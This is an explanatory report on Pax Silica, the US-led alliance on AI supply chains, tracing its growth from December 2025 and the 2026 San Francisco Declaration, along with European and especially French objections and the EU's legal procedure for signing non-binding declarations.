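# European objections to the expansion of Pax Silica, the US-led AI alliance

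## Pax Silica before November 2026

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that cooperates on the supply chains behind artificial intelligence (AI), from minerals to chips to data centres. On 12 November 2026, Luca Bertuzzi's Euronews article *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* reported that Washington wanted to turn the alliance into a wider economic security pact, which partners would endorse in San Francisco that Sunday. EU countries had raised concerns about vague definitions, a clash of terminology over "superintelligence", and risks to the EU's freedom to make and enforce its own rules.

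The United States and nine partners signed the new San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), citing the Financial Times, wrote that some EU member states feared the American rules were too broad and could affect European technology policy (*美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*, 2026). The Financial Times still expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within the week. All four already belonged to Pax Silica.

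### The AI supply chain

The AI supply chain is everything that goes into building and running AI: minerals, energy, chip-making machines, chips, data centres, networks and transport. At several points in the chain, one country or company has such a large market share that everyone further down depends on it. Governments worry about this dependence as a matter of economic security, which means protecting a country from harm or pressure through trade, investment or supply.

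The chain starts in mines and refineries. Refiners turn silica into the silicon used in chips, and electronics manufacturers also need rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and many other components. Ore often travels to another continent before anyone can use it. China is strongest at this stage, especially in refining, and customers have learned from its export controls (rules requiring a government license to sell listed goods abroad) how exposed they are. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State who designed Pax Silica, said at a January 2026 Hudson Institute event, *Pax Silica* (2026), that companies had started to study their supply chains only after those controls set off a crisis.

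Many of the largest American chip companies design chips but own no factories. They send their designs to a manufacturer and get finished chips back. Helberg complained that such a company may not know where the minerals came from or who the suppliers further up the chain are.

The manufacturer, in turn, needs machines that very few firms can build. The hardest to replace are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML dominates the advanced end of this market, and *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, treats the company as the bottleneck in lithography. This is Europe's most valuable position in the supply chain. Elcano's analysts doubt that Europe takes full advantage of it, because the lack of a cohesive industrial policy for semiconductors weakens its bargaining power.

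Most of the world's most advanced chips are made in Taiwan. Helberg seems to have had the island in mind when he spoke of a supply chain "concentrated in a single volatile geographic point". He also estimated, from memory, that the members of Pax Silica together had roughly 76% of the world's capacity to make chips of all kinds. He did not say whether that figure includes Taiwan, which has attended Pax Silica meetings but has not signed. China's share of production is growing for older, cheaper designs, known as mature-node chips, which accounted for 88% of global chip sales by volume in 2023. The US Congressional Research Service projected in 2026 that China could have 38.2% of world production of these chips by 2030.

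Finished chips go into data centres, which need a lot of electricity and fast cable connections to their users. Gulf states such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) mainly offer cheap energy and money to invest.

The ships and ports that connect all of these stages can also fail. During the Iran war of 2026, traffic through the Strait of Hormuz stopped for several weeks, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (June 2026). Helberg concluded that cables, ports and shipping corridors had become targets.

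No country, including the United States, can supply all of this alone. IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) quotes Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau presenting that as an advantage in June: "No single nation holds every link in these technologies' supply chains". It is also why Washington needs European signatures. Without the Netherlands, a chip alliance has no control over the machines that make the most advanced chips.

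### The Washington summit and the founding text

The alliance began at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed the founding text, the Pax Silica Declaration: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica. The Korea Times (2025) described the signing as part of the Trump administration's push for global "AI dominance" and its effort to counter China's control over critical minerals.

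According to Asia Times, the Netherlands and the UAE took part in the summit but did not sign the declaration, Taiwan attended as a special guest, and Canada and the EU reportedly joined related discussions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development also had guest status. India was absent, and Indian critics called this a missed opportunity.

Helberg had been in his post for about two months. Before that he had worked at Google, advised the head of the data company Palantir, and founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with members of Congress. He had also served on a congressional commission on China and written *The Wires of War*, a book about technology and the struggle for global power. At the Hudson Institute he denied that Pax Silica was a China strategy and called it "an America strategy". The distinction is thin, since in the same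 talk he complained about an unnamed country that drives down commodity prices by dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) whenever competitors appear.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short, at about 500 words, and general. Its signatories state a shared vision of closer economic partnership and encourage joint work on every layer of the technology, including software, AI models, networks, chips, manufacturing, transport, minerals and energy. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to buy from reliable partners who keep to fair market practices. In exchange, they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of technology shaping the AI economy. They also intend to build trusted data centres, cables and communication systems, and to take complementary action against overcapacity and dumping.

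One sentence of the declaration became more important later. In it, the signatories agree that they should help one another enforce their "respective policies" against outsiders who might gain improper access to, or power over, sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The declaration defines neither term. Because the policies are "respective", each government keeps its own and is expected only to cooperate in enforcing them. The declaration specifies no funding, sets no deadline, creates no secretariat and does not mention China.

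The declaration's loose text made it easy to join but raised doubts about whether it would lead to anything. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reported that when journalists pressed Helberg in December on what signatories would have to do, he mentioned information sharing and gave few other details. He did not directly answer an Australian reporter who asked whether members would have to cut exports to China. Hess, an analyst quoted in the article, thought the documents pointed to "a largely symbolic gesture". She added that even if governments took the declaration seriously, investments would need five years, or more realistically ten, to produce results.

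### From seven signatories to 25

Qatar and the UAE signed in mid-January 2026. Helberg emphasized that Israel and Qatar, whose relations are deeply hostile, had now signed the same document. India followed on 20 February, the last day of the AI Impact Summit it hosted. Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found India's decision unsurprising but its speed unexpected, though Helberg had told his Hudson audience three weeks earlier that he looked forward to welcoming India the next month. Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* (2026) explains that India brought the alliance chip designers, the capacity to process critical minerals, and political weight.

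Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway signed between March and May, bringing the number of signatories to fourteen. The largest group signed around a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Landau named nine new signatories there: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU.

Published totals for that week differ. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gave 22 signatories, based on Helberg's speech, while The National and Asia Society both gave 24. The higher figure fits better with the State Department's list. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten newcomers on it that week, which brings the previous 14 to 24. Italy signed at the end of July, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline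 from a Washington think tank, lists 25 by August. The number 35, which also appears in coverage of the summit, refers to a separate statement on AI opportunity.

The United Kingdom was the only European signatory in December 2025, but by August 2026 there were at least nine, counting the EU itself.

| European signatory | Date of signature | EU member state? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12 December 2025 | No |
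| Sweden | 17 March 2026 | Yes |
| Finland | 16 April 2026 | Yes |
| Norway | 6 May 2026 | No |
| European Union | 23 June 2026 | (the Commission signed on its behalf) |
| Germany | 23 June 2026 | Yes |
| Greece | 23 June 2026 | Yes |
| Netherlands | June 2026 | Yes |
| Italy | 31 July 2026 | Yes |

Portugal's status is doubtful. Some lists include it with the date 26 June, but they also add El Salvador and Paraguay, and a total of 25 can include only one of the three. Estonia is an observer. France and Poland, two of the EU's largest economies, do not appear among the signatories, although the EU itself does.

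The Dutch took the longest to join. They attended the first summit, described themselves a few days later as a partner that had not signed, and then waited six months before signing. The Dutch debate centred on ASML. Officials and people in the industry worried that membership would further limit what the company could sell to China.

### Programmes and money

Helberg calls Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", and the State Department has announced a series of programmes in keeping with that description. The announcements don't establish how much it has spent, because they can come before any of the steps in US federal spending. Congress first appropriates money, an agency obligates it by signing a grant or contract, and the recipient is then paid.

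The largest sum is for the Pax Silica Fund. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. It said it would work with Congress on the allocation and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. It presented a Pax Silica Investor Consortium the same month. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reviewed public records in November and could not establish how much of the $250 million, if any, Congress had appropriated or the department had obligated or paid out.

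Pax Pass, which Helberg unveiled at the June summit, is a platform for moving valuable AI goods through Panama. Trusted shippers would get advance approval and faster processing. Software would verify the cargo and estimate each shipment's risk. Helberg attached $50 million in foreign assistance to the platform.

On 12 August the State Department opened a competition for a cargo-verification platform that would also start in Panama, under the name Silicon Highway. This looks like the procurement stage of the same scheme, since the description and the $50 million figure both match, so the money should probably be counted only once in the alliance's budget. Applicants had eight days to apply. The department expected to make up to three awards of up to $50 million each, but the public listing gave total programme funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times cautioned that the discrepancy does not prove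 the money was missing. As of 17 November its reporters had found no confirmed recipient and no sign that work had begun, though an award could exist without appearing in a search.

The Panama project's platform would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to help select which consignments to inspect more closely. Customs officers could then concentrate on risky cargo, and decisions would remain subject to national law. But a company that failed to qualify as a trusted shipper would wait longer than its competitors, and Bureaucracy Times said it was unclear who could see the data and how a firm would get an error corrected. Both questions would matter to European exporters of chip-making equipment.

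The Foundry School is a training programme that the State Department is setting up with Stanford University. Helberg signed a memorandum of understanding with Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, to develop seminars and a curriculum in advanced manufacturing, which institutions in member countries could adopt.

The alliance's plans for industrial zones have gone furthest in the Philippines, which joined in April, when a 4,000-acre hub at New Clark City, north of Manila, was announced. In May the head of the Philippine agency in charge of the site said that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. The terms remained open half a year later. Smith (2026), in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*,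 noted on 23 November that the hub had not been on the agenda when President Trump visited, although Philippine trade officials still hoped for a framework by the end of the year. In June Helberg announced plans for a second zone, in Kazakhstan, to serve mineral security.

In an explanatory statement for the 2027 budget, the Senate Appropriations Committee called on the State Department to produce a strategy that covers Pax Silica. The statement is committee guidance and does not by itself have the force of law.

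### The policy agenda

Helberg's third line of work, alongside new members and projects, was what he called policy. At the Hudson Institute in January, he said it covered securing critical infrastructure, protecting sensitive technologies, promoting a "pro-innovation agenda" on AI, and countering dumping. He also talked about limits on members' dependence on any one supplier, which governments would tighten over time, and about deregulation that Washington would coordinate with its partners.

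His host, Joel Scanlon, asked what the nine governments that had signed by then had committed to. Helberg replied that they would need a shared understanding of what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. He reasoned that countries tying their supply chains together for a generation do not want to learn from the news that a foreign military now owns a partner's biggest port. He thought members accepted the need for this conversation in principle, but admitted that there was a long way to go.

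By June he was also describing Pax Silica as a rival to other international approaches. He told the Financial Times that no existing grouping was "purpose-built to manage the AI economy" and that the alliance would promote "innovation sovereignty", according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). He contrasted this with the UN's Global Digital Compact, which emphasises digital sovereignty, the aim of not depending on foreign suppliers for essential technology. Many European politicians share that aim, but he argued that it leads countries to pay for the same things twice.

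In May and June, while the EU was preparing to join, some policymakers and analysts there had already warned that membership could limit its freedom to act on export controls and chip policy. Supporters answered that membership would make supply chains more resilient, and *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) added that it could bring new opportunities for European business. The text the Commission signed in June was still the founding declaration of December 2025, which left both key terms undefined. Washington later offered its definitions in the San Francisco Declaration.

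## What the San Francisco Declaration says

The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026 with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They signed it at a meeting that Helberg had convened and that the State Department called the Pax Silica Founders Retreat.

The same ten countries had been the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, between December 2025 and February 2026. None of the members that joined later signed in San Francisco, so the United Kingdom was the only European signatory. The EU had not finished its internal coordination in time. The Philippines did not sign either. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the planned hub, which would be about the size of 3,000 football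 fields.

The US State Department presented the San Francisco Declaration as a step from shared principles to "a working partnership with a common baseline", according to the Indian news agency ANI's account of the department's press release (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). The baseline is a joint description of the technologies and infrastructure that the signatories want to protect.

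### Economic security

The *San Francisco Declaration* states that economic security is fundamental to national security. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* only mentions the two together, in a promise to strengthen "economic and national security cooperation". It does not define economic security, and says only that "true economic security" requires fewer excessive dependencies and new ties with reliable partners.

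Economic security deals only with harm or pressure that works through trade, investment or supply. For example, a government that controls nearly all the rare earths another country buys could stop deliveries until that country changes its foreign policy. The country could then no longer decide freely, even though no military force had been used. A second supplier would restore some of its economic security.

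National security is wider than economic security because it covers every serious threat to a state and its people, including many with no economic side, such as a foreign submarine mapping the approaches to a naval base. The two overlap when a business deal has military effects, for example if a hostile state buys a chip designer and uses its designs in missiles.

Trade protection shields domestic producers from foreign competitors. For example, a government might put a tariff on imported cars to keep a struggling carmaker in business, even though the imports come from friendly countries and buyers can choose from a dozen brands. The tariff helps the carmaker's owners and workers, but it does little to protect the country from foreign pressure because no one was in a position to apply any.

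Supply-chain resilience is the ability to keep goods moving during an interruption, or to recover quickly from one, whatever the cause. A factory with several months of stock and a second shipping route could have kept working when traffic through the Strait of Hormuz stopped in 2026. Resilience contributes to economic security because a threat to cut off supplies is weaker when the buyer has alternatives, but it does not protect a company's designs from theft.

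Governments often have trouble separating economic security from trade protection. A duty on cheap imported metal may save the only refinery outside China, but it also raises its owners' profits. A useful test is whether the country would still have a supplier in a crisis without the duty. The distinction matters because international trade law gives governments more latitude when they act to protect essential security interests. If economic security is fundamental to national security, more trade measures can qualify, including those that mainly help domestic industry.

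### What the signatories want to protect

The declaration covers two classes of assets related to the supply chains of "Super Intelligence" (SI): sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. SI is the State Department's name for the coming stage of AI, although according to a footnote, the term simply means AI for some participants.

Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to these supply chains, along with components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities. They include technologies that could do serious damage if stolen, illicitly transferred or acquired with hostile intent. The new holder might gain a significant military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or threaten national and economic security in some other way.

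This description seems to cover a Dutch lithography machine along with the software that runs it, the mirrors and lasers inside it, the engineers' knowledge of how to adjust it and the factory's ability to assemble it. Because the description also refers to economic leverage, a technology can qualify even if it has no military use, as long as whoever controls it could put pressure on other countries. Mature-node chips might qualify on that ground, because so many manufacturers need them.

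Critical infrastructure consists of the physical and digital systems that support SI supply chains and essential services. The signatories list ports, terminals, transport networks, communications and logistics systems, energy networks, and digital platforms for coordination and management. They are concerned about disruption, degradation and hostile control of these systems, and about unauthorised exposure of the data that flows through them. Helberg's example from January, a foreign military controlling a partner's biggest port, is a case of hostile control. Data exposure is less visible, since someone who can read a port's cargo records may learn which company is sending chip-making equipment to whom without delaying a ship. The cargo platform that the State Department plans for Panama would hold such records, so it would probably count as critical infrastructure too.

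Governments protect technologies mostly by controlling who obtains them, for example through export controls or checks on foreign buyers. They protect infrastructure such as ports and power grids with rules on ownership, cybersecurity and the choice of suppliers. The ten governments have agreed on the descriptions of each class, but each government still chooses its own tools. One of the main European complaints became that the descriptions are not precise enough to guide that choice.

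### Coercion, non-market practices and illicit transfers

The signatories recognise the importance of addressing economic coercion, supply-chain disruptions and "non-market policies and ...", which they define as those that distort competition and affect investment and innovation. A government uses economic coercion when it withholds trade or investment, or threatens to, to make another government change its policy. Typical non-market practices include subsidies and cheap loans from state banks, which let companies sell at prices they could not otherwise sustain.

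In the minerals industry, distorted competition can lead to coercion. A new refinery needs years of sales to repay its investors. If a subsidised competitor cuts its prices whenever a rival plant is about to open, investors expect to lose money and invest elsewhere. Customers get low prices but remain dependent on a single supplier, whose government can later threaten to cut them off. Helberg described the price-cutting part of this pattern at the Hudson Institute.

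The San Francisco Declaration proposes reducing excessive dependencies through supply chains that are both diversified and trusted. A European magnet maker that replaced one Chinese refinery with three others in China would have more suppliers but would not meet the second condition, because Beijing could still stop all deliveries with one decision. Diversifying among trusted partners usually costs more, at least at first, and the ten governments have not agreed on who should pay the difference.

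The passages on technology transfer received more attention in the Gulf. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, emphasised the effort to combat unauthorised transfer and misuse. The declaration covers several different events under this heading. A hacker who copies chip designs commits theft, and a trader who sends chips on to a third country without the necessary licence makes an illicit transfer. An investor from a hostile state can also acquire technology by buying a small software company, perhaps without breaking any law. To prevent such purchases, governments need the power to review investments, and they differ in how much of it they have.

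The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect both classes of assets from undue access, influence or control. They took most of this wording from the founding declaration.

### The five working groups

The governments proposed five working groups to put these aims into practice. The published descriptions are brief, but Helberg's earlier speeches and projects give a better idea of what some of the groups might do.

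One group will deal with pro-innovation policy frameworks, which Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes as policies to encourage innovation. New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reports that in February Helberg wanted a "pro-innovation, pro-adoption approach to AI policy" and said that the United States would resist the "extraterritorial reach" of burdensome regulation. The EU's AI law applies to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU, so European regulators have particular reason to follow this group's work.

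A group on adoption will promote the use of SI in key sectors of the economy. The United States has a commercial interest in this, since faster adoption abroad would presumably mean more sales for American companies, although the signatories have not committed to buying from any particular country. In the same speech, Helberg promoted the American AI Exports Program, a government effort to spread American AI among partner countries, as the United States' "signature AI diplomacy initiative".

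Another group is responsible for supply-chain cooperation across the whole SI technology stack, from minerals to software. Members could use it to match their strengths, for instance by linking Australian ore with Japanese processing and Korean chip factories. The founding declaration already encouraged such partnerships but did not create a regular forum for officials to arrange them.

The group on "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs will work on secure locations for investment and industry. The zones planned for the Philippines and Kazakhstan look like early examples. The group would have to reconcile investors, who want predictable rules and protection from political interference, with host governments, which want to keep their own courts and police in charge. Manila, for example, has refused to let its zone operate under American law.

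The remaining group handles SI security and resilience. Of the five, it seems best suited to detailed work on sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. If the signatories ever drew up a common list of products to control, they might start here, though they have not announced such a plan.

The working groups give officials a reason to keep meeting, which the founding declaration did not. They could produce common standards within a year or never produce any. Bureaucracy Times pointed out that the governments had not said how they would carry out their commitments or how Congress and the public could judge the results.

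### Changes since the founding declaration

Much of the San Francisco Declaration repeats ideas from December 2025. Signatories of both texts want fewer excessive dependencies, a level playing field for companies, protection for private investment and access to new technology for partners. The main additions are the descriptions of the two asset classes and the working groups.

| Subject | Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025) | San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) |
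|---|---|---|
| Security | Economic and national security side by side | Economic security as fundamental to national security |
| Sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure | One sentence, no definitions | A description of each class and of the harms to prevent |
| Threats | Non-market practices, overcapacity, dumping, undue access or control | Also economic coercion, supply disruption, theft and illicit transfer |
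| Enforcement | Cooperation on "respective policies" | Stronger enforcement of national policies |
| Responsibility | Shared vision of economic partnership | Protection of the assets as a "shared endeavour" |
| Organisation | None | Five proposed working groups |
| Main term | AI | SI |

The tone has also changed. In 2025 the signatories wrote mostly about prosperity, investment and new markets, with a few sentences on protection near the end. In San Francisco they described themselves as aligned partners acting "in defence of the prosperity and independence of our peoples". A government that joined Pax Silica mainly for investment could reasonably see this as a different undertaking.

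The declaration has no common control list, which would name individual products, often with technical thresholds, so that exporters could check whether a machine needs a license. Its descriptions are much more general. A Dutch exporter could conclude from them that lithography is sensitive, but could not tell which models its government should keep from which customers.

The declaration also imposes no trade restrictions. 观察者网 observed that the signatories had created no binding joint limits on exports to China, and Radar Digital noted that the text does not automatically introduce tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations. It provides for no court, inspection system or penalty for a government that does nothing. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) had called the founding declaration non-binding, and the new one is also non-binding.

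The text could still harm a company that sells to China. The company's own government would still have to decide on any new restriction, but officials who wanted one, as well as American negotiators, could now point to a description which that government had signed.

### Helberg's case for shared responsibility

Helberg told the Financial Times, in an interview that 观察者网 reported, that the technology for designing a chip, the equipment for making it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. He considered the declaration important because the participants had agreed to treat the security of all three as a shared responsibility. The State Department said that no country could secure the foundations of the SI era alone, and that the prosperity it expected from SI would depend on resilient supply chains and infrastructure.

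His argument is strongest where one country's carelessness can undo another's efforts. If the United States protects a chip design but a partner's factory using the same design has poor security, a thief will go to the factory. American export controls have a similar weakness if a buyer can get an equivalent machine from a company in another country. The signatories make this point by affirming that the vigilance of all strengthens the security of each.

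Shared definitions are a sensible first step towards such cooperation. Partners can hardly warn one another about a suspicious buyer if they disagree about which technologies are sensitive. Shared definitions also help companies, because otherwise each country a component passes through would assess it differently.

Europe would have a lot to contribute. Besides the Dutch lithography machines, 观察者网 mentions Germany's strength in industrial automation, precision manufacturing and key components. Helberg's argument for shared responsibility therefore gives European governments some bargaining power, since there would be large gaps without them.

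The costs, however, may fall unevenly. If the partners decided to keep a certain machine from China, its maker would lose sales, while every partner would benefit from whatever security resulted. Helberg's reasoning supports coordination, but it does not settle who should decide what is sensitive or who should compensate the losers. The declaration leaves both questions to later negotiation. A government can accept his account of scattered supply chains and still object to American definitions of what is sensitive.

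### China's answer

Most observers, with good reason, read the text as aimed at China, though it does not name the country. Economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised technology transfer are complaints that Washington regularly makes about Beijing. The dependence that the signatories want to reduce is largely on Chinese refining. According to 观察者网, the Financial Times called the agreement the latest American attempt to rely less on supply-chain links that China controls, especially rare earths.

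American diplomacy before the signing supports this reading. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reported in August that Washington was about to tell many countries to choose between its AI coalition and a competing Chinese framework. The State Department had prepared a letter asking the 35 signatories of its separate statement on AI opportunity to align their AI cooperation with the United States, which it hoped would limit China's access to resources for advanced AI.

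The press immediately linked the declaration to China. Maxwell described the pact as an agreement to secure the global AI supply chain against China, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) placed the signing "amid competition with China". Earlier, Decode39's *Undersecretary Helberg explains Pax Silica and the Indo Pacific AI play* had said that the alliance's emphasis on diversification and concentrated minerals made its strategic intent clear, even though Beijing was not named.

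Not naming China probably made the declaration easier to sign. Many members trade heavily with China and would hesitate to endorse an open accusation. The same is true in Europe, where manufacturers sell to Chinese customers and depend on Chinese minerals. The general wording also lets each government tell Beijing that it joined to protect supply chains, not to target any particular country.

Beijing did not accept that description. On 16 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China had always regarded AI as the common wealth of humanity. The spokesperson added that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles in AI, but should develop and govern it together so that it serves everyone. Nine days later, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) went further and accused the signatories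 of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain".

The declaration restricts no trade, so "blockading" is too strong a word, although Beijing may have future restrictions in mind. The charge of exclusivity is better founded, because the signatories reserve their closest cooperation for trusted partners. The foreign ministry's answer, as 观察者网 quoted it, did not mention the dependence on Chinese minerals that is why many of the signatories are cooperating.

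Trump himself was in Shenzhen with China's president, Xi Jinping, only days after the signing.

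## What a signature commits the EU to, and who signed

The Pax Silica Declaration and the San Francisco Declaration are political declarations, in which governments state shared intentions without taking on legal duties. A government that ignores one may lose its partners' trust, but no court can order it to comply. European governments still argued for more than two months in the spring of 2026 over whether the EU should sign the Pax Silica Declaration, and in November they hesitated over the San Francisco Declaration.

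### Declarations, treaties and EU laws

A treaty is an agreement binding under international law. A state that breaks one owes reparation to the other parties, which may be able to take it to an international court. Many governments need their parliament's consent to ratify a treaty.

A text's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. In 1994 the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, ruled that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement because they listed commitments that both sides had accepted. The court reached this conclusion even though Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to bind his country.

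Treaties usually say that the parties "shall" do something, and they state when the duties begin. The founding declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reprinted, opens with "We affirm" and "We recall". It says only that signatories "will endeavor" to give partners access to technology. The San Francisco signatories also "affirm" and "recognise". It would be hard to persuade a court that either text was a treaty.

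The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, adopt them. A regulation such as the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, then applies directly to companies in every member state, and authorities can fine those that break it. Signing a political declaration cannot amend or suspend the AI Act, because only another EU law can do that.

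The difference also matters for EU countries that stayed out of Pax Silica. A treaty concluded by the EU binds all member states, including any that voted against it. The EU's signature on a political declaration has no such effect, so France and Poland acquired no legal duties in June. But they have a general duty under the EU treaties to cooperate loyally with the Union, which could make it awkward to work openly against a position the EU has adopted.

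### Effects without legal force

Non-binding texts can shape binding rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, is not a treaty and cannot bind its members. Experts from the participating governments agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The EU then copies the dual-use list into an annex of its own export control regulation, which legally requires European companies to get a licence before shipping the listed goods out of the EU.

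The San Francisco working groups could have a similar influence. If the group on security and resilience drew up a list of chip-making machines it considered sensitive, no signatory would have to adopt it. But a Dutch official deciding on an export licence would know that the country's partners had agreed on the list, and a minister who wanted to approve the sale would have to explain why. Governments in the group could at least argue over the list before it was agreed. This is one of the better reasons for signing, even for governments that dislike the text.

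Nearly all EU countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus, so each of them can block an addition to its control list. The United States convenes Pax Silica, however, and many EU countries are not members in their own right. The published accounts of the San Francisco Declaration do not explain how the working groups would make decisions.

A signature also creates expectations that can go beyond the text. The letter that the State Department drafted in August warned partners that they could not also join China's rival AI framework, according to The Next Web's *Pax Silica: US tells 35 countries to pick a side on AI* (2026). The founding declaration does not forbid cooperation with China. A country that ignored the warning would break no law, but Washington might stop counting it among the trusted partners to whom the declaration offers technology.

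Finally, one declaration can lead to another. The June statement, as MLex summarised it, commits its signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. It was issued at the summit where most of the European members first appeared as signatories of Pax Silica. A government that had joined for minerals and chips could be discussing AI regulation within days, and a wider security text five months later. It was free to refuse each time, but refusing is harder for a member than for an outsider because the other members will ask why.

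None of this is inevitable. Many political declarations have no noticeable effect, because governments lose interest or the officials who wrote them move on.

### Who decides for the EU

When the EU negotiates a treaty, the Council authorises the negotiations, the Commission usually conducts them, and the Council then decides whether to sign and conclude the result, in many cases only with the European Parliament's consent. The EU treaties do not set out an equivalent procedure for non-binding texts, and the Commission used to think that this left it free to sign some of them on its own authority. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2016 in *Council v Commission* (case C-660/13).

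The case was about financial contributions from Switzerland, which is not an EU member but has extensive access to the EU's market. In 2006, Switzerland agreed to contribute a billion francs to development projects in the ten countries that had joined the EU two years earlier. Representatives of both the Council and the Commission signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding setting out the terms. When Croatia joined in 2013, the EU wanted a contribution for it as well. The Commission negotiated an addendum worth 45 million francs, and that October it decided to sign it without first asking the Council to approve the final text. The Council asked the Court to annul that decision.

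The Commission relied on Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, which makes it responsible for representing the Union abroad in most fields. It also argued that the addendum stayed within what the Council had wanted from the negotiations. The Council relied on Article 16, which gives it the task of making policy. It argued that the decision to enter into even a purely political commitment with another country was a policy choice.

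The Court sided with the Council, although it accepted that the addendum was not legally binding. It held that assessing whether an agreement with a non-EU country serves the Union's interests, which must happen before the EU signs, is part of making policy and falls outside the power to represent the EU. The Commission had kept to its instructions, but the Court ruled that this was not enough, because the Council cannot know at the start of a negotiation what the result will be. The Court annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a new decision could replace it, so the arrangement with Switzerland continued.

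The reasoning fits Pax Silica because signing a declaration on AI supply chains means choosing partners and priorities, even if the declaration does not oblige the EU to do anything. The Commission therefore needs the Council's approval before it signs. This gives the member states a say as a group, but each has a veto only in fields where the Council must decide unanimously, such as most foreign and security policy. The European Parliament has no equivalent right to approve a non-binding text.

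Member states' governments now often get involved before talks begin. In autumn 2025, for instance, their ambassadors discussed a planned security and defence partnership with India and invited the Council of the EU to authorise negotiations. A Council record lists the item under the heading "Authorisation to negotiate a non-binding instrument".

### France's objections and the June accession

The Commission first sought such an authorisation for Pax Silica in March 2026 but did not get it. Paulic reported in *Semiconductors*, an article for the Brussels news service Agence Europe, that the ambassadors failed to agree on 27 March because France would have voted against. If they had agreed, the decision would have gone to the agriculture ministers for approval on 30 March. Ministers in any field can adopt a decision that the ambassadors have already settled.

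According to Paulic's sources, France feared that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests, and pointed to its US-centred governance and a risk of technological dominance. Bertuzzi (2026), in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, reported on 1 June that France had presented the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe and as contrary to the EU's own aim of depending less on foreign suppliers. On 3 June, the same day ambassadors were to vote on Pax Silica, the Commission was due to present a package of measures to further that aim.

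"Colonise" is an exaggeration for a 500-word declaration that any signatory can ignore. The complaint about governance has more substance, because the US wrote the founding text before the EU was involved, chooses when and where members meet, and announces the programmes.

It is less certain that France was alone. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* noted that France disputed reports that it had held up the mandate by itself. The voting rules give some support to France's account. When the Council decides by qualified majority, at least four countries are needed to block a decision. If France was alone, either the decision required unanimity or the other governments preferred not to outvote one of the EU's largest members on such a matter. Bertuzzi also found that several other governments wanted to know how the alliance would be governed, how it related to the G7 group of large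 industrial democracies, and whether it could limit the EU's freedom to control exports and screen foreign investment.

Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour and wanted the EU to present a united front towards Washington. By then some member states had already joined on their own, which put pressure on the rest to act together. The Commission wanted the EU to sign as a bloc and argued that membership would help it coordinate with like-minded partners and create openings for European companies.

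To win over the doubters, the Commission sent the Council a written statement. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* describes its contents in some detail:

- The Pax Silica Declaration is "not legally binding", and nothing in the initiative interferes with the EU's internal decision-making.
- Cooperation is "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy of the European Union", and it leaves the EU's rules on dual-use exports and investment screening as they are.
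- The Commission will keep the Council regularly informed and seek its guidance, especially on upcoming meetings, their outcomes and any change in the substance of the initiative.
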